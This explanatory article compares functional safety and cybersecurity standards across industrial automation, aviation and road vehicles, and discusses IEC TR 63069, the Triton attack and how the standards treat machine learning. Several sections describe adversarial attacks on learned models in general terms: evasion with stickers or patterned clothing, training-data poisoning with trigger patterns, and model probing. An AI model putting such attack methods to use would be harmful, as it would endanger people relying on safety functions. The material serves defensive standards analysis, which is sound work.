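# How functional safety and cybersecurity standards are joined in industry, aviation and road vehicles, and what they say about attacks on machine learning

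## What safety standards and security standards each do, and how attacks on machine learning fall between them

Functional safety and cybersecurity are branches of engineering that protect people from technical systems that go wrong. Functional safety deals with faults and errors, such as a worn-out sensor or a requirement that a programmer misread. Cybersecurity ("security" for short, or "information security" in aviation texts) deals with people who deliberately break into or interfere with a system. The two have separate standards, experts and vocabularies. This did little harm while the controllers of chemical plants, aircraft and brakes had hardly any connection to the outside world. Once these controllers were networked, standards bodies began to write bridging documents, which set out how safety work and security work on the same system should fit together. Industrial automation has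 IEC TR 63069, aviation has DO-326A, and the road vehicle standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 refer to one another. Meanwhile, manufacturers have started to put machine learning into the same systems, often to interpret camera images, and learned models are open to a kind of attack that fits neither discipline well.

### The logic of functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its basic guide (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to an input.

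The guide's longer example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Lifting the cover cuts the power and applies a brake. Hazard analysis comes first and identifies how the machine could cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. These requirements define the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe the injury could be (a bruise or a lost hand) and how often someone lifts the cover. In the guide, the result is safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on a scale of 1 to 4.

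Engineers treat failures of such a function differently depending on their cause. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, separates random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, which people introduce through errors in specification or design. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from past records. IEC (2010) gives methods for turning such rates into a failure probability, with an allowance for a single cause that disables several parts at once. A systematic fault has no useful rate, because a wrong line of code fails whenever the same conditions recur and never otherwise. The standards therefore regulate the development work, requiring reviews, tests and records, with more rigour at the higher levels. The developer uses the results as evidence for a safety case, a written argument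 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

IEC 61508 is the parent standard of this approach. It applies to any safety function that relies on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, such as emergency shutdown in a chemical plant or railway signalling, and covers the equipment from concept to disposal. Committees in several sectors have based their own standards on it.

Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. It covers the software on board aircraft. The aircraft safety assessment gives each piece of software a development assurance level (DAL) from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, none of which is a failure rate. Developers instead build confidence in the software by tracing code to requirements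 and testing it against them.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and deals with malfunctions. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could control it, to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that arises without a malfunction, as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, and for foreseeable misuse by the driver. Many errors of learned models also occur without a malfunction.

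### The logic of security

Security work starts by assuming that someone may attack the system. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines an asset as an object that has value, such as the messages that control the brakes. An attacker is a person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In threat analysis, engineers identify who could attack a system, by what path and with what effect. They then choose countermeasures that block the path or make it harder to follow.

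In this scheme, ease of attack plays the role that failure rate plays in safety work, and it changes over time. A protection that worked last year may fail against an attack method published this year. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) compared the main safety and security standards in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* and found that the two disciplines differ on this point, among others. A safety case normally stays valid until someone makes a major change to the system or its use, but a security argument has to cope with much faster change, because a newly discovered vulnerability can invalidate it even when the product has not changed.

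The main security standard for industrial plants is the IEC 62443 series, which the International Society of Automation was still extending in December 2025 (ISA, 2025). Under Part 3-2, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC, 2020), engineers define the system, divide it into zones (groups of equipment with common protection needs) and conduits (the connections between zones), assess the risk to each, and give each a target security level (SL). SL 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and SL 4 against attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources and specialist skills. SILs also have four levels, but they can't be converted into SLs or vice versa, because a SIL describes how rarely a function may fail and an SL describes how strong an attacker the zone or conduit must withstand.

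### Why a system needs both

Suppose a chemical vessel has a relief valve that opens when the pressure passes a limit. Two sensors measure the pressure, and either can open the valve. Plant records show that each sensor fails to respond in 0.5% of the cases when it is needed. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together in 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 case in 40,000. Engineers do not assume full independence, since the sensors may share a power supply or come from the same bad batch. They commonly correct for this by assuming that some fraction of failures, say 5%, affects both sensors at once. The probability of a joint failure is then about (0.95 × 0.005)² + 0.05 × 0.005, or 1 in 3,700, which is still about 18 times lower than the probability that a single sensor fails.

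An attacker with access to the network over which both sensors report can send the same false reading in the name of each. Given such an attack, the probability of a joint failure is close to 1, however good the sensors are. The attacker can also wait until the pressure is already rising. The figure of 1 in 3,700 was correct for a situation in which nobody wanted the sensors to fail. Security alone would not protect the vessel either, because a perfectly defended network can carry readings from worn-out sensors, and no threat analysis establishes how fast the valve has to open.

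The same reversal occurs in cars. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) analyzes a headlamp system whose parts communicate over a CAN bus, the standard network inside a vehicle. This network very rarely fails by accident, but an intruder who can reach it can easily make it fail. Mühlberg (2022), in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT*, makes the general point that safety engineers expect the weather and human error to stay within certain limits, but an intelligent adversary can act outside them.

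Redundancy, the standard remedy in safety work, also loses much of its value against attackers. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (2021) calculated the effect of adding redundant sensors, so that an attacker must compromise all of them to go unnoticed. The first extra sensor helped most. After that, the calculated figure for the system hardly changed, from 0.0121 with one extra sensor to 0.0119 with three. The model uses assumed probabilities, so only the pattern deserves much weight. Johnson and colleagues add that every redundant or diverse component gives the security team more attack options to examine.

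### Evasion, poisoning and model probing

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned models through their inputs, their training data or repeated queries. The standard taxonomy comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A camera that reads road signs and slows the car accordingly can illustrate the main types of attack.

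Evasion alters a model's input during operation so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, someone puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the camera system misreads it as a speed limit sign.

Poisoning alters the training data, or a pre-trained component, so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training set, labelled "speed limit". The camera would then work well on other signs but mistake a real stop sign with such a square for a speed limit sign.

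Model probing means querying a model repeatedly to learn how it behaves or what it contains. For example, someone could buy the same camera, show it hundreds of altered signs on a workbench and note which ones it misreads. In safety work, probing matters mostly as preparation for evasion.

In its classic form evasion is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture, f the model and t the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces it:

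minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. An attacker without that knowledge can query the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and develop the attack on that, which often works on the original because different models learn similar boundaries between classes. Attacking a real sign is harder than attacking a digital file because the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different lighting, but researchers have done it with stickers on road signs. The evasion attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe outside research settings are mainly fraud against face recognition and phishing pages that get past a detector, and the phishing attackers used simple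 tricks such as cropping and blurring. The danger to safety functions is thus well demonstrated, but the evidence comes from researchers, not accident records.

### No broken rule and no defect

The sticker attack reaches the car through its camera, which receives light from a public road as usual. Nobody has entered the car's network, stolen a password or changed any code. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) classified eleven kinds of attack by whether each violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. They judged that evasion, poisoning and model stealing do not, while tampering with a model during download, backdoors built in by a malicious supplier, and ordinary exploits of the surrounding software do.

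Whether poisoning breaks access rules depends on where the training data comes from. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay without breaking such rules, because it learned from what the public said to it. An attacker who breaks into a car maker's protected server to change its training pictures does violate access rules. But if the maker collects pictures from customers' cars or the internet, the attacker may only need to supply some. It is much clearer that evasion need not break access rules. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) reach the same view in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, arguing that an attacker can make a learned system fail through an intentionally open interface while the infrastructure stays intact. They propose that testers count an attack as successful when it makes the system violate its operational objective, whether or not anyone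 gained access.

These attacks are also difficult for safety engineers, because no part has worn out and the software runs the model exactly as its developers trained it. There may be no faulty line of code to find, since the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input lies in millions of learned numbers. ISO 21448 comes closest to covering these attacks because it deals with functions that fail without a malfunction. But an engineer looking for hazards such as low sun and dirty signs estimates how often they occur, and a sticker optimised to fool a particular camera has no natural frequency to estimate.

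Putting stickers on a stop sign differs from sawing it down, which nobody expects a standard to prevent. Anyone who knows the junction would notice a missing sign, but a stickered one still looks like a stop sign to every human who checks. Existing definitions could be stretched to cover the sticker attack. The model's sensitivity to stickers could be called a systematic fault, because the specification should have required resistance to them. ISO/SAE 21434 also defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a learned model's sensitivity is surely a characteristic. The definitions therefore don't have to exclude these attacks, and the gap depends on whether a document requires anyone to look for them and how much force that document has.

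### What force the documents have

An international standard contains requirements on which national committees have reached consensus. A technical specification also contains requirements, but on a subject still too unsettled for a full standard. A technical report contains only information. According to the foreword of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), a committee may propose one when it has collected material that differs in kind from the content of a standard, such as material on the state of the art. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), numbered IEC TR 63069, is a technical report with 30 pages of guidance. A publicly available specification is provisional, is published quickly to meet an urgent need, and has a limited life.

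IEC describes all its publications as recommendations, and ISO/SAE 21434 states that its use is voluntary. These standards gain force when a customer writes them into a contract or a regulator refers to them. Aviation has an established way of doing this, called an acceptable means of compliance. The law states in general terms what an aircraft must achieve, and the regulator publishes one way to show compliance that it will accept. An applicant may propose another way but must convince the regulator that it is as good. The American and European regulators both recognise DO-178C in this way, which makes it close to compulsory in practice.

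Four coverage questions apply to every document, whatever its type:

1. Does it name attacks on learned models?
2. Does it require developers to analyse them?
3. Does it give methods against them?
4. Does it set the evidence that is enough?

A technical report can do well on the first and third questions without obliging anyone to do anything. A general standard may require developers to analyse all threats, which on a generous reading includes these attacks, but give them no method. The fourth question is the hardest because the science offers little to put into a standard. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another circumvented thirteen published defences. The defences that have held up best also have drawbacks. Training on manipulated examples usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, randomised smoothing gives guarantees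 only for changes below a certain size, and formal verification requires heavy computation. A standard can define "enough" for a pressure sensor as a probability backed by decades of records, but a good test result for a camera under attack may hold only until someone tries a stronger attack.

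## How IEC TR 63069 joins IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 in industrial automation

IEC published TR 63069 in May 2019 to help engineers apply IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to the same plant. It is a technical report, so its recommendations are not binding, and a company can comply with both standards without using it. The strength of the connection between safety and security in a plant therefore depends first on what the two standards say about each other.

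### Security in IEC 61508 and safety in IEC 62443

IEC 61508:2010 covers security in a few clauses, which the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces. The scope clause excludes requirements for security policies and services. For the hazard analysis, clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to determine the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis. If they identify threats, they should then carry out a vulnerability analysis and specify security requirements (clause 7.5.2.2). Notes refer them to IEC 62443 for guidance.

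In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An engineer must therefore consider whether someone might sabotage the relief valve of a chemical vessel, but can comply without a threat analysis even after concluding that someone might. No clause requires anyone to install a security countermeasure. A software supplier's safety manual must describe any security measures the supplier has taken, but the supplier need not have taken any. The chapter compares these clauses with weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, recorded at nuclear plants in 2015, such as operators charging their phones from USB ports in the control room and default passwords left unchanged. According to the chapter, the clauses would not eliminate any of these weaknesses.

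IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries, is stricter. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, meaning the sensors, controllers and valves that carry out the safety functions. Engineers must describe the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken. The design must be resilient against the risks they identify. The engineering interface, through which staff change the safety program, must have access protection, and staff may enable write access only through a documented procedure.

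IEC 62443 addresses safety through essential functions, which IEC defines as functions needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. These include safety functions, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and operate it. IEC 62443 also counts the safety system as part of the industrial control system, even where the two are physically separate.

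Security engineers must therefore protect the safety system, but they cannot count its protective effect as a security countermeasure. IEC 62443 allows a countermeasure to work by minimising the harm that an attack can cause, but TR 63069 adds a note that these words do not relate to functional safety. On that reading, a relief valve that opens after an attacker has overheated a vessel is not a security countermeasure, even though it reduces the harm from the attack.

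### Two domains and a protected environment

IEC sells TR 63069, and the free preview ends partway through the definitions. The public sources on the later clauses are the table of contents, passages quoted by critics, and *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019), a post by a member of the drafting group on a mailing list for safety engineers.

The introduction to IEC TR 63069 raises the question of whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". The report's definitions suggest cooperation between separate teams. The safety domain consists of the activities that assigned people carry out under IEC 61508, together with the results, and the security domain is defined the same way for IEC 62443. In the safety domain, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, while in the security domain it is the expected loss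 from a particular threat exploiting a particular vulnerability. The report keeps both definitions and adds "safety" or "security" after the word "risk" where the meaning could be unclear.

IEC TR 63069 has a sensible but incomplete table of twelve terms with multiple definitions. Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld who has worked on the revision of IEC 61508, became the report's most persistent critic. In *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (2019), he objected that six of the twelve terms have only one definition, and that IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 share around 60 terms with more than one. The definitions differ moderately to significantly for about half of these, he found.

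TR 63069 uses IEC 62443's definition of an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. This matters for learned models because the definition hardly covers the sticker attack on a camera, which evades no security service.

The report's central idea is the security environment, which IEC defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, quotes a draft of clause 4.2 under which the environment includes the countermeasures at its perimeter, those that govern how the units inside it interact, and those within each unit. For the chemical vessel, these might be a firewall around the sensor network, a check that each pressure reading really comes from the sensor it names, and a lock on the controller's program. The safety function operates inside this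 protection. According to a note, the environment is not the same as an IEC 62443 zone.

This approach appeals to component makers as well as to safety engineers, who can treat security as settled and get on with their own analysis. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for communication standards, has a specification for sending safety data between machines. Under its *Security policy* clause, the final application needs an appropriate security environment, and the finished system must undergo a threat analysis under IEC 62443. The specification contains no security requirements of its own, and compliance tests don't cover security. A supplier can therefore certify a safety component on the assumption that someone further down the chain will provide the protection.

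### The guiding principles

Clause 5 contains three guiding principles. Under the first, "protection of safety implementations", countermeasures should effectively guard safety functions against threats, and "evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures." Safety engineers need to tell the security team which functions prevent harm and what the worst outcome of losing them would be, and they receive an assurance in return. In Hunter's reading, security specialists must first satisfy themselves that the countermeasures have minimised the risk to the safety system, and only then can the safety engineers proceed on that basis.

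Conversely, Hunter takes the principle of "protection of security implementations" to mean that safety functions should not open a way around the security countermeasures. His example is a railway interlocking, which prevents signals from sending two trains onto the same track. An intruder could misuse the emergency keys and passwords that staff keep for it. Engineers might also postpone security updates to avoid changing a tested system, which would leave a published vulnerability open. The safety team has to tell the security team about such access routes and update restrictions, and the security team has to provide protection that works with them.

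Hunter reads "compatibility of implementations" as mainly about security measures that accidentally damage safety. A security program might block a legitimate command as a suspected attack. A certificate might expire and lock operators out during an emergency, or a penetration test on a live system might trigger the interlocking. The security team has to tell the safety team what it plans to install or change, and the safety team has to reply with limits, such as the longest acceptable delay for a shutdown signal.

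Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, identified the difficulty in this arrangement. If safety engineers may ignore security, security engineers cannot know which countermeasures could harm the safety of the system, because they depend on safety engineers to examine the countermeasures and tell them. The compatibility principle and the assumption of effective countermeasures are therefore in tension, unless "assume" means something weaker than "ignore".

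### The life cycle and what the teams exchange

Clause 6 has a diagram of how safety and security interact and a table of recommended activities for each stage of the life cycle. IEC recommends these activities to plant owners, system integrators, suppliers, service providers and authorities. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, an undated training module by the engineer Ian Gibson, gives the fullest public account of the exchanges between safety and security. It goes through an annex of the committee draft of IEC TS 63069, the technical specification planned as the report's successor. The work it describes takes place late in preliminary engineering, before the cost and schedule are fixed.

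| Step in the draft | Lead | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Safety | System diagrams, equipment inventory, initial safeguards | Hazards and safety functions |
| Allocation of safety functions | Safety | Hazards and safety functions | Worst-case consequences, position of safety controllers in the network |
| Initial security risk assessment | Security | Major hazards and worst-case consequences | Worst-case risk for each group of equipment |
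| Division into zones and conduits | Security | Initial risk evaluation, location of equipment | Zone, conduit and data flow diagrams |
| Initial safety requirements | Safety | Zone and conduit diagrams, allocated safety functions | Required data flows, initial safety requirements |
| Detailed security risk assessment, if the initial risk is too high | Security | Hazards, safety functions, initial safety requirements, known vulnerabilities | Attack scenarios, remaining risk, security requirements |
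| Consolidation | Both | Safety and security requirements | One reconciled set of requirements |

In the vessel example, the safety engineers find that the vessel could burst and specify a valve that opens above a certain pressure. They tell the security engineers that the worst case is an explosion and give them a diagram showing the valve's controller. The security engineers then know that this small controller, one of hundreds, should be in a well-protected zone, and they return a diagram of the zones and permitted connections. The safety engineers may notice that the valve needs a reading from a sensor in another zone and add that data flow to their requirements. In the detailed assessment, the security engineers work out how someone could falsify the reading. If the safety and security requirements cannot both be met, the project goes back to its scope and basic policies.

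This sequence differs from the approach Ladkin attributed to the 2019 report, which he reduced to four steps: assess the security risk and choose countermeasures, declare the countermeasures to be the security environment, analyse safety as if security were assured, and continue development as usual. In the draft, the hazard analysis comes before the security assessment, and the teams exchange material several times. The security team has the safety requirements when it specifies countermeasures, which answers Squair's question.

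The draft still leaves a gap early in the process, because the inputs to its hazard analysis do not include threats. Some accidents would happen only if someone deliberately sent a sequence of commands, such as closing the outlet, raising the heat and then freezing the pressure display. The project may not identify these accidents until the detailed security assessment, which it skips if the initial risk looks tolerable.

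### Risk, trade-offs, misuse and incidents

Clause 7 of IEC TR 63069 places the safety and security risk assessments side by side under a higher-level risk assessment. Each team passes its results to someone responsible for the whole plant, who must weigh them together. Consequences are fairly easy to compare, because an explosion does the same harm whether a fault or an attack caused it. Likelihood is much harder to compare, because a failure rate and an estimate of an attacker's skill have no common unit. The person weighing them is therefore probably relying on judgement, even if the result is presented in a risk matrix.

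The next heading in IEC TR 63069 is trade-off analysis. Suppose the security team wants operators to log in before they can use the control panel, and the safety team wants the emergency stop to work within a second, for anyone. A reasonable compromise is to exempt the stop function from the login and keep the panel in a locked room. The safety team supplies the time limit, the security team explains what the exemption would expose, and both teams receive a record of the decision. The report covers this subject in less than one page, which seems very little for the point where safety and security conflict.

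IEC then places reasonably foreseeable misuse under safety, and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions under security. Misuse here means predictable human behaviour that the supplier did not intend, as when a worker wedges a guard open to save time. If the same worker does it to injure a colleague, the case belongs to security, and safety engineers should pass it on. The distinction is hard to apply to equipment, though, because the open guard looks the same in both cases. A shared password is even harder to classify, because operators share it for convenience and an intruder can later exploit it. The clause ends with a heading on combining password protection measures.

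Clause 8 covers incident handling, which IEC defines as detecting, reporting, assessing, responding to and learning from security incidents. The safety team can help by reporting shutdowns it cannot explain, which may be the first sign of an intruder. The security team should tell the safety team whether the safety system can still be trusted. It also needs the safety team's advice before it disconnects anything, because cutting a network connection can leave operators unable to see the process.

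### The Triton attack

A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tested the idea of a protected environment. The security company FireEye, which investigated, named the malware Triton. The attackers gained remote access to a workstation used to program the plant's safety controllers and used it to load their own code into the controllers. A physical key switch on the controllers would have stopped this, but someone had left it in the programming position. Staff attributed a shutdown in June to an equipment fault. In August, some of the controllers failed an internal check because their redundant processors no longer held matching code. The plant shut down safely, and investigators then found the malware.

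Hunter cites the attack to show that an exploited vulnerability does not always lead to danger, although engineers must assume that it can. The attack also shows that protection can lapse without any change to the design. As designed, the key switch was an effective countermeasure, but it stopped being one when somebody turned the key, and a safety evaluation from years earlier would not have revealed that. The June shutdown called for the handover that clause 8 needs, because an unexplained trip of a safety controller should have been reported to a security specialist at once. Safety engineering also deserves some credit, since the check that revealed the attack was an ordinary diagnostic for faulty hardware and software.

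A small calculation shows how much rests on the assumption. Let p be the probability that a safety function fails when needed although nobody has tampered with it, and q the probability that an attacker has disabled it by then. The total probability of failure is:

P = q + (1 − q) × p

For a function that operates only rarely, SIL 3 corresponds to p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If p is 1 in 2,000 and q is zero, as engineers following the principle may assume, P is also 1 in 2,000. If q is instead 1 in 100, P rises to about 1 in 95, which is in the SIL 1 range. For P to stay within the SIL 3 range, q would have to be below about 1 in 2,000.

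Nobody can measure q to that precision, because engineers do not know every vulnerability or how determined an attacker will be. This is Hunter's main defence of the principle. In fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, the cautious rule is to set an unknown probability to 1. That would make P equal to 1 for any function that depends on the countermeasures, and no SIL would be attainable. Engineers must therefore choose between an assumption that is certainly too optimistic and one that makes the calculation useless. Hunter's argument justifies leaving q out of the SIL calculation, but not out of the decision about whether the plant is safe enough.

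### The case against the assumption

Ladkin agrees that countermeasures should be effective, but objects to assuming that they are. By his account, the draft does not require anyone to check that the security assessment is complete. An earlier post, *"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018), gives the example of a control computer connected to a turbine in another building by cables with signal repeaters. Engineers who assume a security environment will include a code that detects random transmission errors, but see no need to encrypt the messages. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept and alter the commands.

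By definition, the environment in this example was never properly established, because the countermeasures should have covered the repeaters. The weakness of the definition is that any successful attack proves that the environment did not exist, but the definition does not help an engineer find that out beforehand. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, made much the same complaint when he compared it to defining a "magic money tree". He and Ladkin repeated their criticism at the 2020 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, where Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the report misleading and Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called its notion of the environment "overly-strong".

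Hunter conceded that the drafters could have phrased the sentence better. He read it as a division of labour in which the security team does the checking. Ladkin replied that some of Hunter's colleagues in the drafting group meant the sentence literally and believed that the two kinds of evaluation should be entirely separate.

The most useful suggestion in this exchange is to adopt the definition of a security environment from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. ETSI describes a security environment by listing its assumptions, assets, threats, threat agents and security policies. A safety engineer can then see which attacks the protection covers and treat the rest as unaddressed. At the Saudi plant, such a list might have included the assumption that the key switch stays in the run position, which someone could have checked at the cabinet.

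### Separate or merged life cycles

The quarrel over one sentence reflects a broader disagreement about whether safety and security should keep separate processes. Hunter thinks integrated risk management would be good but is impractical, because no one can assure the effectiveness of security with the certainty that safety engineers expect. A practical reason to keep the processes separate is that security changes faster, as PERA's module also stresses, so every patch could reopen the safety case if the two were fully merged.

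Johnson and colleagues defend separation on different grounds. They reject separating the risks completely, but argue that most attempts at integration extend a safety technique and discard much of the security information. They propose "independent co-assurance", in which each discipline builds its own argument with its own methods and the two exchange specified information at synchronisation points. This is close to the scheme in the draft of TS 63069.

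The argument for merging the safety and security life cycles starts from the hazard analysis. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) describes a method that adds security threats to the analysis in IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machinery. In a case study, the method revealed hazards that the traditional safety analysis would have missed. This is good evidence that hazard analysis should consider attackers, but weaker evidence for a merged life cycle, because the method was compared only with safety analysis alone. A separate threat analysis might have found the same hazards if its results had gone back to the safety team.

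Ladkin's case for joint work is more general. Safety engineers draw fault trees and security engineers draw attack trees, and he regards these as essentially the same technique, so unintentional and intentional malfunctions of electronic equipment can go into one analysis. He grants that the two fields have different notions of risk, but thinks engineers should address this difference instead of using it as a reason to work separately. He also argues that separate analyses leave contradictions unresolved. In his analogy, one engineer wants an airport terminal open around the clock so that the vending machines are always available, and another wants it open only when a guard is on duty. Somebody has to compare the two demands, and TR 63069 provides for this in its trade-off clause, but only as a recommendation.

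Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote in the same exchange that most of the safety and security assessments he sees are separate, and that in some cases the safety assessor is not allowed to read the security recommendations. He and Hunter agreed that the two sides need to review each other's work and decide what takes priority.

Merging safety and security also raises a difficulty with assurance levels. Squair asked whether a whitelist, which lets only approved messages through to a safety function, needs the same level of assurance as the function itself. Ladkin thought it did, and that this created another complicated problem. If a whitelist had to meet the development rules for SIL 3 software, a security team could no longer update it in an afternoon. Keeping safety and security separate therefore has an engineering benefit, provided that a failed whitelist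 leaves the valve able to open.

On balance, the arguments support assuring safety and security separately but requiring the two sides to meet, especially during the hazard analysis and whenever either side changes something. Hardly anyone in the debate publicly defends complete separation, and there is little evidence for fully merging the two processes. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the meetings should be required.

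IEC came closest to merging the safety and security life cycles in PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020). This publicly available specification contained requirements as well as guidance. It covered organisation, management of change, risk assessment, development, operation and decommissioning, and its joint risk assessment process had a separate clause on resolving conflicts. The merger was only partial, because PAS 63325 did not aim to define a completely new life cycle. It built on the two existing ones and added coordination at typical stages.

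PAS 63325 needed only a simple majority to pass, and IEC's rules limited its validity to four years. IEC withdrew it on 2 January 2025, shortly after that period ended, so the date is not evidence of whether the approach worked in practice. According to PERA's module, the committee is combining the content of PAS 63325 with that of TR 63069 to form the new specification.

### The machinery counterpart

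IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), numbered TS 63074, is a narrower document for machine builders. It deals only with security threats that could stop a machine's safety-related control system from keeping the machine safe, so theft of production data, for instance, is outside its scope. It goes through the basic requirements of IEC 62443, such as authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, and tabulates how each might influence the safety control system. It also has clauses on remote access, portable devices and wireless connections.

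In this sector, the handover is often between companies. The maker of a press may never see the factory network a customer connects it to. TS 63074 therefore has an annex with examples of the information that the device supplier, the machine manufacturer, the integrator and the user should exchange. For example, a safety device supplier would have to disclose how someone can gain access to the device, and a user who later opens a remote connection would have to reassess the risk.

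TS 63074 focuses on intentional malicious actions, but it excludes deliberate changes to wiring, the exchange of components and the physical bypass of a safety device. For example, it covers an attacker who disables a light barrier through the network but not one who bridges the contacts with wire. It began as a technical report in 2019 and became a technical specification in 2023. CENELEC adopted the same text in Europe as *Safety of machinery* (2024).

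### Current status and revision

TR 63069 is still in its first edition. IEC gives 2026 as its stability date, when the committee must confirm, withdraw, replace or amend it. CENELEC adopted the report in Europe in 2020, and a European review that opened on 5 January 2026 ended on 20 February with a decision to confirm it. A replacement, TS 63069, is nevertheless under way. DIN, the German standards institute, began the project on 25 April 2025 and lists it as *Framework for safety and security*. Its scope now includes "requirements and recommendations", whereas TR 63069 only explains and provides guidance. PERA's module describes the draft's contents as purely informative at that stage, so it is uncertain how much of TS 63069 will be binding.

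IEC 61508 is also being revised, and in 2019 Ladkin reported two rival proposals for its third edition. His own would have made the two recommended security analyses mandatory and required developers to address the vulnerabilities they found and show that they had met the resulting security requirements. The other would have excluded security analysis. The outcome lies between the two. Voting on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC describes it as containing security requirements in the hazard and risk analysis but nowhere else. A note refers readers to TR 63069, still in its 2019 version, for how to coordinate safety and security.

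## What industrial safety standards say about machine learning and attacks on it

Suppose a factory replaces the fence around a robot arm with a camera. A machine learning model checks each picture for people, and the arm stops when the model detects one. IEC 61508 applies because stopping the arm is a safety function, and IEC 62443 applies because the camera and its controller are part of an industrial control system. Someone then prints a pattern on overalls that makes the model miss whoever wears them. Most of the industrial guidance on this attack is in a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence (AI), and the safety and security standards themselves contain very little.

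### Learned models in TR 63069 and IEC 62443

The table of contents of IEC TR 63069 has no entry on machine learning, so any mention of it would have to be in a general clause, such as the one on vulnerabilities and examples of their root causes.

The IEC 62443 series is more likely to cover machine learning, because standards bodies keep revising it. Part 4-2 contains the technical requirements for components such as sensors and controllers. In February 2026 CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, issued a draft amendment that revises nearly every requirement in this part to fit the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft also adds acceptance criteria and an evaluation method, but none of its headings refers to learned models either.

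The closest headings are input validation, software and information integrity, and physical tamper resistance. The camera could meet all three requirements and the arm would still not stop for the person in patterned overalls. Input validation usually means rejecting data that has the wrong format or lies outside a permitted range, and a picture of that person would pass such a check. Integrity checks can reveal that someone has replaced the model file, but this attack does not require replacing it. Tamper resistance protects the camera's housing, which the attacker does not touch.

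### The rating of AI in IEC 61508 and the third edition

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, has tables that rate development techniques for each SIL. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition rates AI as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at any higher level. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but should explain why and agree it with the assessor.

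The table entry is narrower than this summary suggests. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report, goes through the same tables, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. The entry reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and comes between graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration in the table on software architecture. Read literally, it concerns software that uses AI to correct faults, so it does not rate a model that looks for people. Whether the entry is read literally or more broadly, its rating does not concern attackers. TR 5469 describes the entry as under review for future editions.

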